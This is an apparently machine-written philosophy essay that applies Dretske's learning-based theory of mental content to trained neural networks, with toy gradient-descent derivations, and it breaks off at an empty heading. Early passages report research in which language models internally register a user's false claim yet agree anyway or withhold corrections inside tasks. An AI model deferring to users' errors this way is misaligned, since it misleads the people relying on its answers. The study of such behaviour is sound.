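# Learning-based theories of mental content and trained neural networks

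## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Learning-based theories of mental content try to explain how a physical state inside an animal or a machine can be about something. They hold that a state comes to mean something when it correlates with certain conditions and learning gives it control over behavior because of that correlation. The philosopher Fred Dretske set out the best-known version in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske wrote about animals and people, but artificial neural networks also learn. A researcher can read every internal state of a network exactly, switch one off, and run the same input again.

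Suppose a user tells a language model, a network that produces text, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Inside the network, a pattern of activity appears whenever a statement in the text is false, but not when it is true. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Training has linked this feature to a correcting reply, and the model answers that the capital is Canberra. Let C be the feature, F the falsity of the statement, and M the reply. Does C mean "this is false"? If so, does the model correct the user because C has that meaning?

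Real models come fairly close to this. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined twelve models and found in each a small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that respond when a statement is wrong. The same heads respond both when the model judges a claim on its own and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its rate of agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. Because accuracy held steady, they also cannot be the only part of the network that registers falsehood.

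The link from C to M depends heavily on the setting. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task whose instructions discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% inside a task. Qwen3.5-Plus, whose rate fell least, went from 98.7% to 79.7%. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the internal states at the false words were nearly identical in the two settings, and the model assigned those words similarly low probabilities. Chen and colleagues infer that the model registers the error either way. This reads a lot into the low probabilities, since an unusual truth can be improbable too.

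There is also some doubt about what F is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that detectors fitted to the internal states for affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that such detectors pick up features that only correlate with truth. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that the pattern behind resistance to a doubting user overlaps only a little with the "truthful" patterns of earlier work. The Sydney case therefore simplifies the evidence. But even a perfect detector of falsehood that reliably triggered a correction would leave both questions open.

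### Content, error and borrowed meaning

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia has content, even though that content is false. A state misrepresents when, like this belief, it represents something as being the case that is not.

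Many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to have content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a state can only be a belief that today is sunny if it would be false on a day without sun. The same entry separates the problem of why a state has any content from the problem of why it has one particular content and not another. A theory could show that C represents something without settling whether C represents falsity, oddness or disagreement with an encyclopedia.

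Some things have meaning only because people give it to them. The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means that drivers must stop, because people use them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived and contrasts it with the underived meaning of thoughts. Plainer words for these are "borrowed" and "original". Thoughts cannot all have borrowed meaning, because giving meaning to something itself requires thought. A theory of mental content therefore has to explain where original meaning comes from without using "means" or "is about".

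The two kinds are hard to keep apart in language models because people can read all of the input and output. If a researcher names C "the falsehood feature", the name has a meaning, but C doesn't get one from it, just as a fuse doesn't get a meaning from its label on the fuse box. The meaning of the model's words is a separate question. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey several arguments that a model's output inherits its meaning from the human text the model learned from. One argument is that a name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, even when a speaker knows little about the thing named, and that a language model may be a late link in this chain. Even if this is right and the word "Canberra" in the reply refers to Canberra, it doesn't follow that C, several layers further in, has any content of its own.

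### Why correlation is not enough

Smoke means fire in the sense that philosophers call natural meaning. This kind of meaning cannot be false. If nothing is burning, haze does not mean fire, even if people take it for smoke. The entry on causal theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how natural meaning differs from the meaning of a sentence, using a patient called Colleen. Her spots mean measles only if she has measles, while the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether she has them or not. To allow for error, mental content must be like the meaning of the sentence, but a bare correlation provides only natural meaning.

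Suppose C appears in response to a statement that is true but sounds peculiar. Intuitively, the detector has made a mistake, but a defender of pure correlation can't call it one, because C correlates even better with the condition "false or peculiar-sounding", which the statement meets. The same reasoning turns any error into a success. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

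*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the scene. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents the object's location. Yet the system's states carry exactly as much information about the scene as they did without the glasses, so counting correlations would not reveal the error.

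In machine learning, "representation" usually has a weaker sense that covers any internal encoding of the input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering vocabulary, but they object when people move from it to claims about what a model represents without explaining what determines that content.

According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories add requirements of use and function. The state must carry information about a condition, and the system must rely on that information in producing its behavior. Researchers can test for both by checking whether the information can be read off the activity, then altering the activity and observing the output. But meeting these two requirements doesn't make it possible for a state to be wrong, so the theories also appeal to function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function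 of pumping. Likewise, a state with the function of indicating F can occur without F, and it is then in error because it fails to perform that function.

Theorists disagree about where the standard comes from. Causal theorists look for it in the causes of the state. Jerry Fodor proposed that foxes set off a person's "cat" state only because cats do, while cats would still set it off even if foxes did not, and that this one-way dependence is why the state means cat. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others look to the state's function, which they define as whatever natural selection favored states of that type for doing. On use-based accounts such as Ned Block's conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning comes from its role in inference within a larger system, and some authors think a network could learn that role from text alone. Dretske starts from correlation, as causal theorists do,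 and appeals to function, as Millikan and Neander do, but he argues that a state gets its function from the individual's own learning, through a process he calls recruitment. A language model has no evolutionary past of the relevant kind, as Landau and Keren point out, but it does have a history of training.

### What is left for meaning to explain

Dretske's best-known illustration of the second question, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but it has nothing to do with the glass breaking, since nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would also have shattered it. The worry is that a thing's meaning never has anything to do with its effects.

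The worry is unusually stark in a network. C is a set of numbers, which the later layers multiply by other numbers and add up, eventually producing a reply. One could work through the whole calculation from the Sydney prompt to the word "Canberra" without asking what C means. Philosophers call the general form of this argument the exclusion problem and associate it with Jaegwon Kim. In the phrase of a topic guide on PhilArchive, physical properties "screen off" mental ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts, this is why the old puzzle about how a soul could move a body remains even though most philosophers no longer believe in souls. The puzzle is now how mental properties could make a difference to what a body does.

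Everyday explanation assumes that the content of a belief affects what the believer does. Someone puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it has frozen, and would not have done so if they had believed it was steaming hot. The PhilPapers topic guide *externalism and mental causation* gives this example and describes a further difficulty. On many theories, content depends partly on things outside the thinker. If someone physically identical to a person here lived on a planet whose lakes held a different liquid, they would be thinking about that liquid and not about water. But the causes of movement seem to be inside the body, in the nerves and muscles.

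The issue is sharper for theories that appeal to history. Landau and Keren retell Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a human being accidentally created when lightning strikes a swamp. The equivalent for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model digit for digit. If content requires a history of learning, then C has content in the trained model but not in the accidental one, even though both would correct the user about Sydney in the same words.

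Dretske accepted that meaning must make a causal difference, and wrote that a theory on which it makes none "can be rejected at the outset". He tries to explain why the system is arranged so that C produces M at all, rather than why M happened just now, and calls this looking for a structuring cause. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* disputes the demand that meaning make a causal difference. In its example, a man is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. That he was going out anyway is a good reason to give for posting it, and it helps others understand what he did, though on Dretske's scheme it was his wife's request that moved him. If reasons can explain actions in this way without causing anything, meaning might also explain behaviour without causing it, and so survive the exclusion argument.

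### How a network learns

A neural network is a large set of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Once training is over, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The numbers the units produce on a particular input are the network's activations. C is a pattern in the activations, so whether it occurs depends on the text. Whatever makes C lead to M is in the weights.

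Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a formula called the loss scores the result. For prediction it is usually

L = −log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If the text continues with "Canberra" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 1.61; at 0.9 it would have been about 0.11.

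Gradient descent then changes the weights. For every weight w, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose slightly, ∂L/∂w, and the training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

w → w − η ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous quantity of text, these steps turn random settings into a working model. Nothing in the formula refers to C or to F. The loss depends on the output alone, and an internal state changes only so far as changing it would have improved the output.

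A model in 2026 is typically trained in several rounds, with different measures of success. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across a vast body of text and code. The result, a base model, continues documents plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then applies the same kind of loss to examples of good replies to prompts. Later stages use some form of reward. People or other models compare replies, or a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, trace one openly documented recipe, Tulu-3, which fine-tunes a base model from Meta on 939,000 examples, then trains it on preferences between replies, then uses reinforcement learning with answers that a program can verify. Recipes vary between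 companies. A model can also improve at a task from examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's activations but not its weights.

Features like C seem to arise early in this sequence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a small mathematical model that develops a state separating true from false text because that state improves its prediction of what comes next. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned descendants and found that the pattern distinguishing true statements from false ones was nearly the same in both, but the pattern behind refusals of harmful requests had changed. A model's response to a falsehood is easier to change. Pandey reports that when Meta revised the later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's rate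 of agreement with users' errors fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the heads that respond to false statements were still there.

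## How learning turns an indicator into a representation

An animal's nervous system has many states that correlate with conditions around it, but most have little effect on what it does. In Dretske's theory, meaning arises when learning puts some of these states in control of behavior. This is much like the change in Meta's Llama model, where an internal state stayed in place but its effect on behavior changed.

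### The rat and the light

Dretske's working example is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that sometimes delivers food. According to Stich's *Building Belief* (1990), when the experimenter closes a switch, a light goes on in the box and a second switch connects the bar to the food dispenser. When the light is off, pressing the bar does nothing. F is the light being on, M is the rat pressing the bar, and C is some state of the rat's visual system that occurs when the light is on.

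C already indicates F before training starts. For Dretske, this means that C is dependably correlated with F, so that C would not be occurring if F did not hold. The correlation only has to be dependable locally. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighborhood where only people press doorbells, but not in one where animals regularly set them off. Indication is very common. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, note that a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates strong growth in the tree's fifth year and, in a dry region, heavy rainfall that year. The rat probably has many states that indicate the light, but before training none of them makes it press the bar.

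Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. The food depends on both the press and the light. Dretske's theory of desire addresses why food works as a reward. After enough such episodes, C starts to cause M, and a hungry rat goes to the bar as soon as the light comes on.

Dretske cares most about why this link formed. C gained control of the bar pressing because it indicates F, the condition under which M produces food. Other states were also active while the rat learned, such as those that respond to the smell of the box, but they did not gain control because the smell was the same whether or not pressing produced food. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have come to cause M. The correlation between C and F therefore helps explain why C causes M. Dretske uses the term "recruitment" for this process, in which learning makes C a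 cause of M because of what C indicates.

Recruitment gives C the function of indicating F, and for Dretske a state with that function is a representation of F. In a passage of *Explaining Behavior* that Lockery and Stich quote, he writes that C gets "a genuine meaning" as soon as its indicating F starts to explain something.

The function makes room for error. Suppose that after training a flash of sunlight puts the rat into state C while the lamp is off. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. The correlation has failed on this occasion, but C got its function from learning that is already over, so C still represents the light as being on, and represents it falsely. Before training, the same flash would have been a lapse in a correlation and nothing more. (Stich doubts that the notion of function is precise enough to single out the light and not, say, the availability of food.)

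Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the account to three conditions. In terms of C, F and M they are:

- States of type C correlate with a feature F of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of type M when it is in a C-state.
- This learning happens partly because C-states correlate with F.

A system could meet the other conditions and still fail the last one. Suppose an experimenter records C with an electrode and gives the rat food whenever it presses the bar while C is active, whether or not the lamp is on. The rat learns to press when C is active, and C still correlates with the light in ordinary conditions. But the light played no part in the learning, so C has not acquired the function of indicating it.

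Butlin presents the conditions as Dretske's test for action, which Dretske defines as behavior that thought governs. A thought can cause behavior without governing it, because its content may be as irrelevant to the effect as the meaning of the soprano's words. When the last condition holds, the correlation that underlies C's content has also helped to create the link between C and M. Dretske calls such a state a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", and borrows the philosopher Frank Ramsey's image of beliefs as maps by which we steer. Lockery and Stich think such states are too crude to model human belief.

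### From information to function

Dretske had an earlier theory, in which learning already fixed content but behavior had a smaller part. He published it in 1981 in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives its central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

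where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, the tank is certain not to be empty.

Dretske argued that a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability of its being true, given the signal, is 1. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say that they have the information that it is. A lower threshold would also allow information to be lost along a chain. If the threshold were 0.9, and A had a probability of 0.91 given B, and B had a probability of 0.91 given C, each link would meet the threshold, but A's probability given C could still be below 0.9.

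Information in this sense cannot be false, so Dretske used learning to explain false belief. Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and things that are not birds, and corrects the child's answers. In time the child develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", that structure has occurred with no bird present. It still represents the airplane as a bird, because learning developed it to carry information about birds. Dretske compares the structure to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place.

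The output does little to determine content in this theory. Dretske agreed that beliefs help to steer behavior, but in a note to the précis he contrasted his view with theories on which a belief's content depends largely on the output it produces. The child's saying "bird" seems to be mainly a sign that the teaching has worked. By 1988, Dretske held that C has no content until learning has made it a cause of some M, and has done so because of what C indicates. This gives him an answer to the worry that meaning doesn't help to explain behavior, since a state can't acquire content unless its correlation with what it indicates has already helped to explain some behavior.

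On Dretske's later view, a state that controls nothing has no content, even if it tracks F perfectly. If a researcher can tell from a pattern in a network's activations that a statement is false, but the network does not use that pattern to produce its output, then the pattern has no content, however accurate the researcher's reading.

### A test in a sea slug

The theory requires a nervous system to have states that indicate particular conditions, sites that can trigger particular movements, and a kind of learning that selectively links the two. Lockery and Stich asked whether real nervous systems meet these requirements. Indicators were easy to find, since Vernon Mountcastle's studies of touch and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision had shown that neural activity varies with stimuli. Work going back to Charles Sherrington had shown that stimulating the right region of the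 brain or spinal cord can produce movements such as a blink or a scratch.

The link between indicator and movement was harder to explain, because in 1989 researchers knew very little about how operant conditioning, the rat's kind of learning, works in cells. They knew much more about classical conditioning, in which reinforcement follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as meat powder followed the bell for Pavlov's dogs. Lockery and Stich argue that the two kinds of learning are alike in the way that matters to Dretske, because in both, many links between indicators and movements are possible, and the one that forms involves the indicator of the stimulus that accompanies reinforcement.

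The best-studied case was *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The siphon has more than twenty sensory neurons, each of which responds to touch in its own region. They connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw its gill much more strongly. In 1983, researchers paired activity in one sensory neuron with tail shocks. The gill's response to that neuron grew, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Physiologists later traced the change to the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

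If F is a touch at one spot, C the activity of the neuron for that spot and M the withdrawal of the gill, Lockery and Stich find the resemblance to recruitment striking. The cases differ in one detail, because learning in the slug strengthens an existing connection, whereas an electrician who installs a thermostat joins parts that had no connection before. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference is harmless, because Dretske needs what C indicates to explain why learning favored this link over the others, and it doesn't matter whether the link is new or only stronger.

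That seems right, but the slug experiments test less of the theory than the resemblance suggests. Nothing the animal does affects whether the shock comes, so the experiments don't test the step in which M benefits the animal. The cellular mechanism also depends on the neuron firing at the right time, not on the touch itself. If an electrode made the neuron fire, the connection would presumably strengthen just the same, as in the imagined case of the rat rewarded for C. In the sea, a touch normally makes the neuron fire, so the correlation helps explain the strengthening, but only indirectly, by explaining why the neuron was active when harm came.

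The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle considered operant conditioning itself and was more critical. She points out that Dretske's theory depends on the notion of function, which he never defines. Stich has the same complaint, and says that Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of the word. Hardcastle also argues that the notion Dretske implicitly uses does not fit the data from operant conditioning.

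She does not think this defeats the theory, and suggests defining function through the changes that learning is known to make in the brain. On her view, explaining behavior then takes only two kinds of fact: which conditions in the world go with activity in a given neural circuit, and which movement the relevant condition triggers. The animal's goals sometimes help to pick out that condition. This definition ties function to things a laboratory can measure. However, Dretske also needs the link to have formed because of the correlation if meaning is to explain anything, and neither kind of fact establishes that.

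### Why the individual has to learn

A thermostat seems to fit much of this account, although it learns nothing. It contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, so the strip's curve indicates the temperature. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because of this. The fact that the strip indicates temperature therefore helps explain why it switches the furnace on and off. But that explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and aims, so the strip's function comes from the engineer.

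No engineer designed the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed in 1999 whose flowers change color at the height of summer. As Butlin points out, the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Because the state correlated with the season, natural selection presumably favored plants in which it caused the change. Dretske still denies that thought governs what the plant does.

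His reason, in *Explaining Behavior*, is that natural selection does not explain why the state changes the flowers' color in this particular plant. It explains only why the plants alive today are of a kind in which the state has that effect, since plants of other kinds left fewer descendants. This plant has its wiring because of the genes it inherited, and would have the same wiring even if the state correlated with nothing in the plant's own surroundings. In the rat, by contrast, the correlation that explains the link held during the rat's own life. A defender of evolved content could reply that the plant has those genes only because of what the state indicated in its ancestors, so the correlation does explain the wiring, though less directly.

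Daniel Dennett raised the general objection in 1991, arguing that it is not clear why learning has to set up the relation between condition, internal state and behavior when evolution or design could do so. Butlin considers two replies. The simple one is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it doesn't explain what would be wrong with counting them. A better reply uses the idea of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An autonomous system has some independence from what its designers knew or, more generally, from the information that went into its initial form. Unlike a thermostat, which cannot go beyond what its engineer arranged, a rat can learn to use a signal that none of its ancestors encountered. Butlin thinks the requirement still needs a fuller defense, but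 grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, makes a broader complaint against "origin chauvinism", the view that a difference in origin alone can make a deep difference between things that are otherwise indistinguishable. He argues that a perfect imitation of a famous wine is just as good as the wine. Dennett was writing about consciousness, but the point carries over to content. He accepts that a robot might in practice need a long infancy, because building in everything an adult needs by hand could be too much work. Cog, a humanoid robot he was helping to develop at MIT, was going to have one. For Dennett, learning is a practical way to arrive at a design, and the same design reached by another route would be just as good.

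Dretske can reply that the history is part of what needs explaining. Lockery and Stich imagine a rat that presses the bar when the light goes on and an identical twin that does not. A full description of the two nervous systems would show how each rat behaves, but we would need to know what happened to the rats to explain how they came to differ. This is a good reason to look at history, but it doesn't show that the history has to be one of learning, since two thermostats from the same factory can also differ because of what their installers did with them. Dretske still needs the point about borrowed function to exclude the thermostats and his claim about the limits of natural selection to exclude the plants, and the second is more doubtful.

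### What Dretske said about machines

For much of his career Dretske denied that computers think. In *Machines and the mental*, Dretske (1985) grants that people can lack many abilities, such as speaking Turkish, and still be thinkers, but holds that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes his remark that if a computer has even the ability to add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached".

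In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) argues that understanding thought means having a recipe for making it from parts that do not already think. A recipe that explains how to make candy cannot list candy as an ingredient. For the same reason, a recipe for thought cannot include other people's interpretations, which excludes any computer whose symbols have meaning only because its programmers or users give them one.

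*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of university course notes, reads the essay as a response to John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, and concluded that following such rules is not understanding. According to the notes, Dretske accepts this and asks what else the recipe needs. He thinks one ingredient is easy to find, since even a compass has some original aboutness. In his 1988 theory, a compass needle indicates magnetic north whether or not anyone looks at it, but it has the function of indicating north only because people use it that way.

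*Minds, machines, and money* (Dretske, 1998) takes its title from a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size and shape and not to its value. The comparison illustrates the worry that a state's content, like the coin's value, has no effect on behavior. That worry applies to brains as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to treat the two differently. If recruitment removes the worry for a rat, it should also remove it for any machine that recruits its states in the same way.

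*Explaining Behavior* seems to allow for such machines. Butlin notes that the book mentions learning in connectionist systems, as neural networks were usually called at the time. Yet Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, concludes that there can be no genuine artificial intelligence. In Butlin's summary, the argument is that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising given the earlier book.

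The two are consistent if "artificial" is used narrowly, so that a machine's intelligence is artificial when its makers installed the links between its internal states and its outputs. The 1993 claim is then close to true by definition, and it does not apply to a trained network, because engineers design the network's layers and training procedure but do not choose the weights that connect C to M. They do choose the training data, but the experimenter also chose the light, the bar and the food, and nobody concludes that the rat's state has only a borrowed meaning. If Dretske meant instead that nothing people build can really learn, he needed a further argument, because nothing in the account depends on the rat having been born.

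*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published alongside Dretske's paper, looks for a middle position by distinguishing a system's acquiring a representational state from a state's becoming representational. A maker could install a state that later becomes a representation, once the machine has interacted with its surroundings in the right way. A trained network copied onto a new computer is a similar case, except that it arrives with links already formed by training elsewhere. Dretske's conditions, which concern what a system itself has learned, do not settle whether the copy inherits the functions along with the weights.

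Butlin applies the conditions to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. As the network trains on labelled pictures, some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas and to raise the probability of the label "panda". It has this effect because training tends to preserve weights that link a pattern correlated with pandas to that label. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, and on Dretske's theory it represents pandas and performs an action when it labels one. Butlin thinks the theory is wrong to count the labelling as an action, since AlexNet pursues no goals, and concludes that agency requires more than Dretske's conditions. One could accept this objection and still hold that the pattern represents pandas.

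## What training explains and what the prompt explains

Butlin's finding that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions depends on the claim that the link from the panda pattern to the label survived training because the pattern correlated with pandas. Nobody could establish that by looking at how the network handles one picture. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a computer mouse to distinguish two kinds of cause. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause, the event that the cursor's movement regularly follows. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, the reason that moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume.

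Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day because the heat sets off a thermostat, which switches on the door's motor. Someone could know every detail of this process and still wonder why the thermostat operates the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps the friend wired it up as a joke. In each case, the heat would open the door in the same way.

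In a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause. The sentence about Sydney produces C, and C and the other activations produce "Canberra". The training history is the structuring cause, which explains why the model has weights that turn this prompt into this reply. If another model's reply to the same prompt agrees with the user, the prompt can't explain the difference between the two replies.

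The mouse example leaves unclear what kind of thing a structuring cause is. Hardware and programming are conditions that exist while the mouse is moving, but Dretske defines structuring causes as events. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, takes them to be past events, such as someone's wiring a thermostat to a heater. The difference matters for networks because the weights correspond to the hardware. If the weights were the structuring cause, F would have no place in the explanation, and an accidental duplicate of a trained model would have the same structuring cause as the original. Dretske must therefore count the events that produced the weights as the structuring cause, since only those events involve F.

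Ludwig adds that a structuring cause is always relative to an effect and a background condition, so the line between training and prompt is not fixed. An instruction not to comment on errors is part of the prompt, but it is a structuring cause relative to a false claim ten lines later, because it puts the model in a condition in which C doesn't lead to a correction.

Claims about triggering are fairly easy to test in a network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat causal explanation as finding what makes a difference to an outcome. One test they describe is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher records an internal state's value on one input and imposes it while the network processes another. In the Sydney case, one could record C while the model reads a true sentence about Canberra, then impose that value while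 it reads the false sentence. If the correction disappears, C was helping to produce it. The weights stay the same throughout, so the test can't show why C has this effect.

### How a correlation changes a weight

A very small network is enough to make "because C indicates F" exact. It has one internal unit c, which is 1 when on and 0 when off, and one output

y = wc + b,

where w is the weight on c, and b, the bias, is a number the network adds whatever the input. The target t is 1 when F holds and 0 when it does not. The loss is half the squared error, ½(t − y)². Let w start at 0, so that c has no effect, and let b start at the average target, which is the best constant guess. Gradient descent then changes w on each example by

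Δw = η(t − b)c,

and the average change over all examples is

E[Δw] = η E[(t − E[t])c] = η Cov(c, t).

The covariance, Cov(c, t) = E[ct] − E[c]E[t], measures how far c and t rise and fall together.

Suppose F holds half the time, and c is on in 90% of the cases where F holds and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. The bias is then 0.5. The weight w rises by 0.5η in the 45% of examples where c is on and F holds, and falls by 0.5η in the 5% where c is on and F doesn't hold. When c is off, w doesn't change. The average change is therefore 0.225η − 0.025η = 0.2η. For a unit that is on half the time whether or not F holds, the increases and decreases cancel, and the average change is 0.

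Later steps continue in the same direction. If b adjusts as w grows, the average change in w is η(Cov(c, t) − w Var(c)), where the variance Var(c) is 0.25. This change reaches zero at w = 0.8, with b at 0.1. The output is then 0.9 when c is on and 0.1 when c is off, which matches the probability of F in each case. The uninformative unit's weight stays at 0 on average.

Dretske's "because" now has a definite sense, which is that without the correlation, and with everything else the same, the link would not have formed. This result depends on the starting bias. If b had started at 0, the uninformative unit would also have gained weight at first, by 0.25η on average, because any increase in the output would have reduced the error. That gain would have nothing to do with what the unit indicates, so a theory of recruitment shouldn't count it.

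Reward gives a similar result. Let the network press a bar with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(wc + b)), where w and b start at 0, so that p is 0.5. A press earns a reward r of +1 when F holds and −1 when it does not, and not pressing earns nothing. A simple policy-gradient rule, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, changes w after each press by ηr(1 − p)c. Averaged over presses and non-presses, the change is

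E[Δw] = η p(1 − p) E[rc] = η × 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.1η.

For the uninformative unit, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.25, so the average change is again 0. This zero also depends on the set-up. If F held three quarters of the time, the average reward for pressing would be positive, and the uninformative unit would at first gain 0.0625η.

F appears in neither formula and matters only because the target or the reward depends on it. In the imagined case where an experimenter rewards the rat for C itself, the target is c. The covariance is then 0.25, so the link forms slightly faster than before, and the correlation between C and F contributes nothing. For "because C indicates F" to be true, c must covary with the target, and it must do so because the target depends on F.

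### Whether meaning does the explaining

Dretske claimed that facts about what a state represents, and not only facts about what it correlates with, can be structuring causes of behavior. In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue that the real structuring causes are something else.

They first argue that if facts about meaning are to be structuring causes, the theory must assign different meanings to states that we would normally say have the same meaning. For example, one rat might learn to press a bar when a light comes on, and another to turn a wheel. We would ordinarily say that both represent the light as being on. But this shared meaning doesn't explain why the first rat presses and the second turns. To explain that, we would have to build the pressing and the turning into the meanings. Ludwig similarly points out that we can know C came to cause some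 movement because of what it indicated without knowing that the movement was M.

Hofmann and Schulte argue that even very finely divided meanings would not explain why an internal state causes its output, because facts about information explain this better. On Dretske's theory, a state C means F if C indicated F and learning made C a cause of some output M for that reason. The fact that C indicated F seems to explain why C causes M without the theory's other conditions. Ludwig had earlier argued that C already causes M by the time it has the function of indicating F, so the function comes too late to explain why C came to cause M.

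Ludwig also substitutes Dretske's definition into the explanation. "C causes M because C represents F" becomes "C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F". Ludwig argues that this fails because the fact that something has an explanation does not explain it. Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past, but then almost everything would represent something.

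The small network supports this second step. On the first update, w is 0 and c has no function, yet the covariance is already 0.2. On later updates, c arguably has a function, but the formula doesn't include it.

The last step of the argument replaces information with something weaker, the fact that C and F occurred together. The covariance of 0.2 describes the source of the examples, but a training run uses a limited sample. Suppose the sample has ten examples and F holds in five. A unit that carries no information about F could by luck be on in four of those five and in one of the others, which would happen in about one in forty samples. Its weight would then change by 0.15η on average over the sample, almost as much as a good indicator's, so coincidence alone would give the unit its link.

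Covariance also has no threshold at which correlation becomes indication. On Ludwig's reading of Dretske, C indicates F only if the probability of F given C is 1 under fixed background conditions. Covariance with the target rises gradually to that point, from 0.05 for a unit that is on in 60% of F cases and 40% of others, to 0.2 for the 90/10 unit and 0.25 for a perfect indicator.

The formula therefore favors Hofmann and Schulte over Dretske on meaning, because co-occurrence in the sample sets the weight. But information explains why the sample came out as it did, and why the same link would probably form again from a fresh sample. With 10,000 examples, the covariance of an uninformative unit would typically be only about 0.0025 in either direction, so luck would almost never produce a value near 0.2. A list of co-occurrences in one sample therefore poorly explains why a link keeps forming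 in networks trained on different samples.

According to Ludwig, Dretske replied at a 1991 meeting that representational properties are still relevant to explanation because they point to the features that do the causing. Ludwig asks why we wouldn't just cite those features, namely what C indicated in the past. One possible answer is that "C means F" is a convenient way to say that C correlated with F and that the correlation produced a link to behavior, which we may know without knowing any details of the training. But representational properties can point to causes without causing anything themselves, and Dretske wanted meaning itself to make a causal difference.

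### Competition from lower-level explanations

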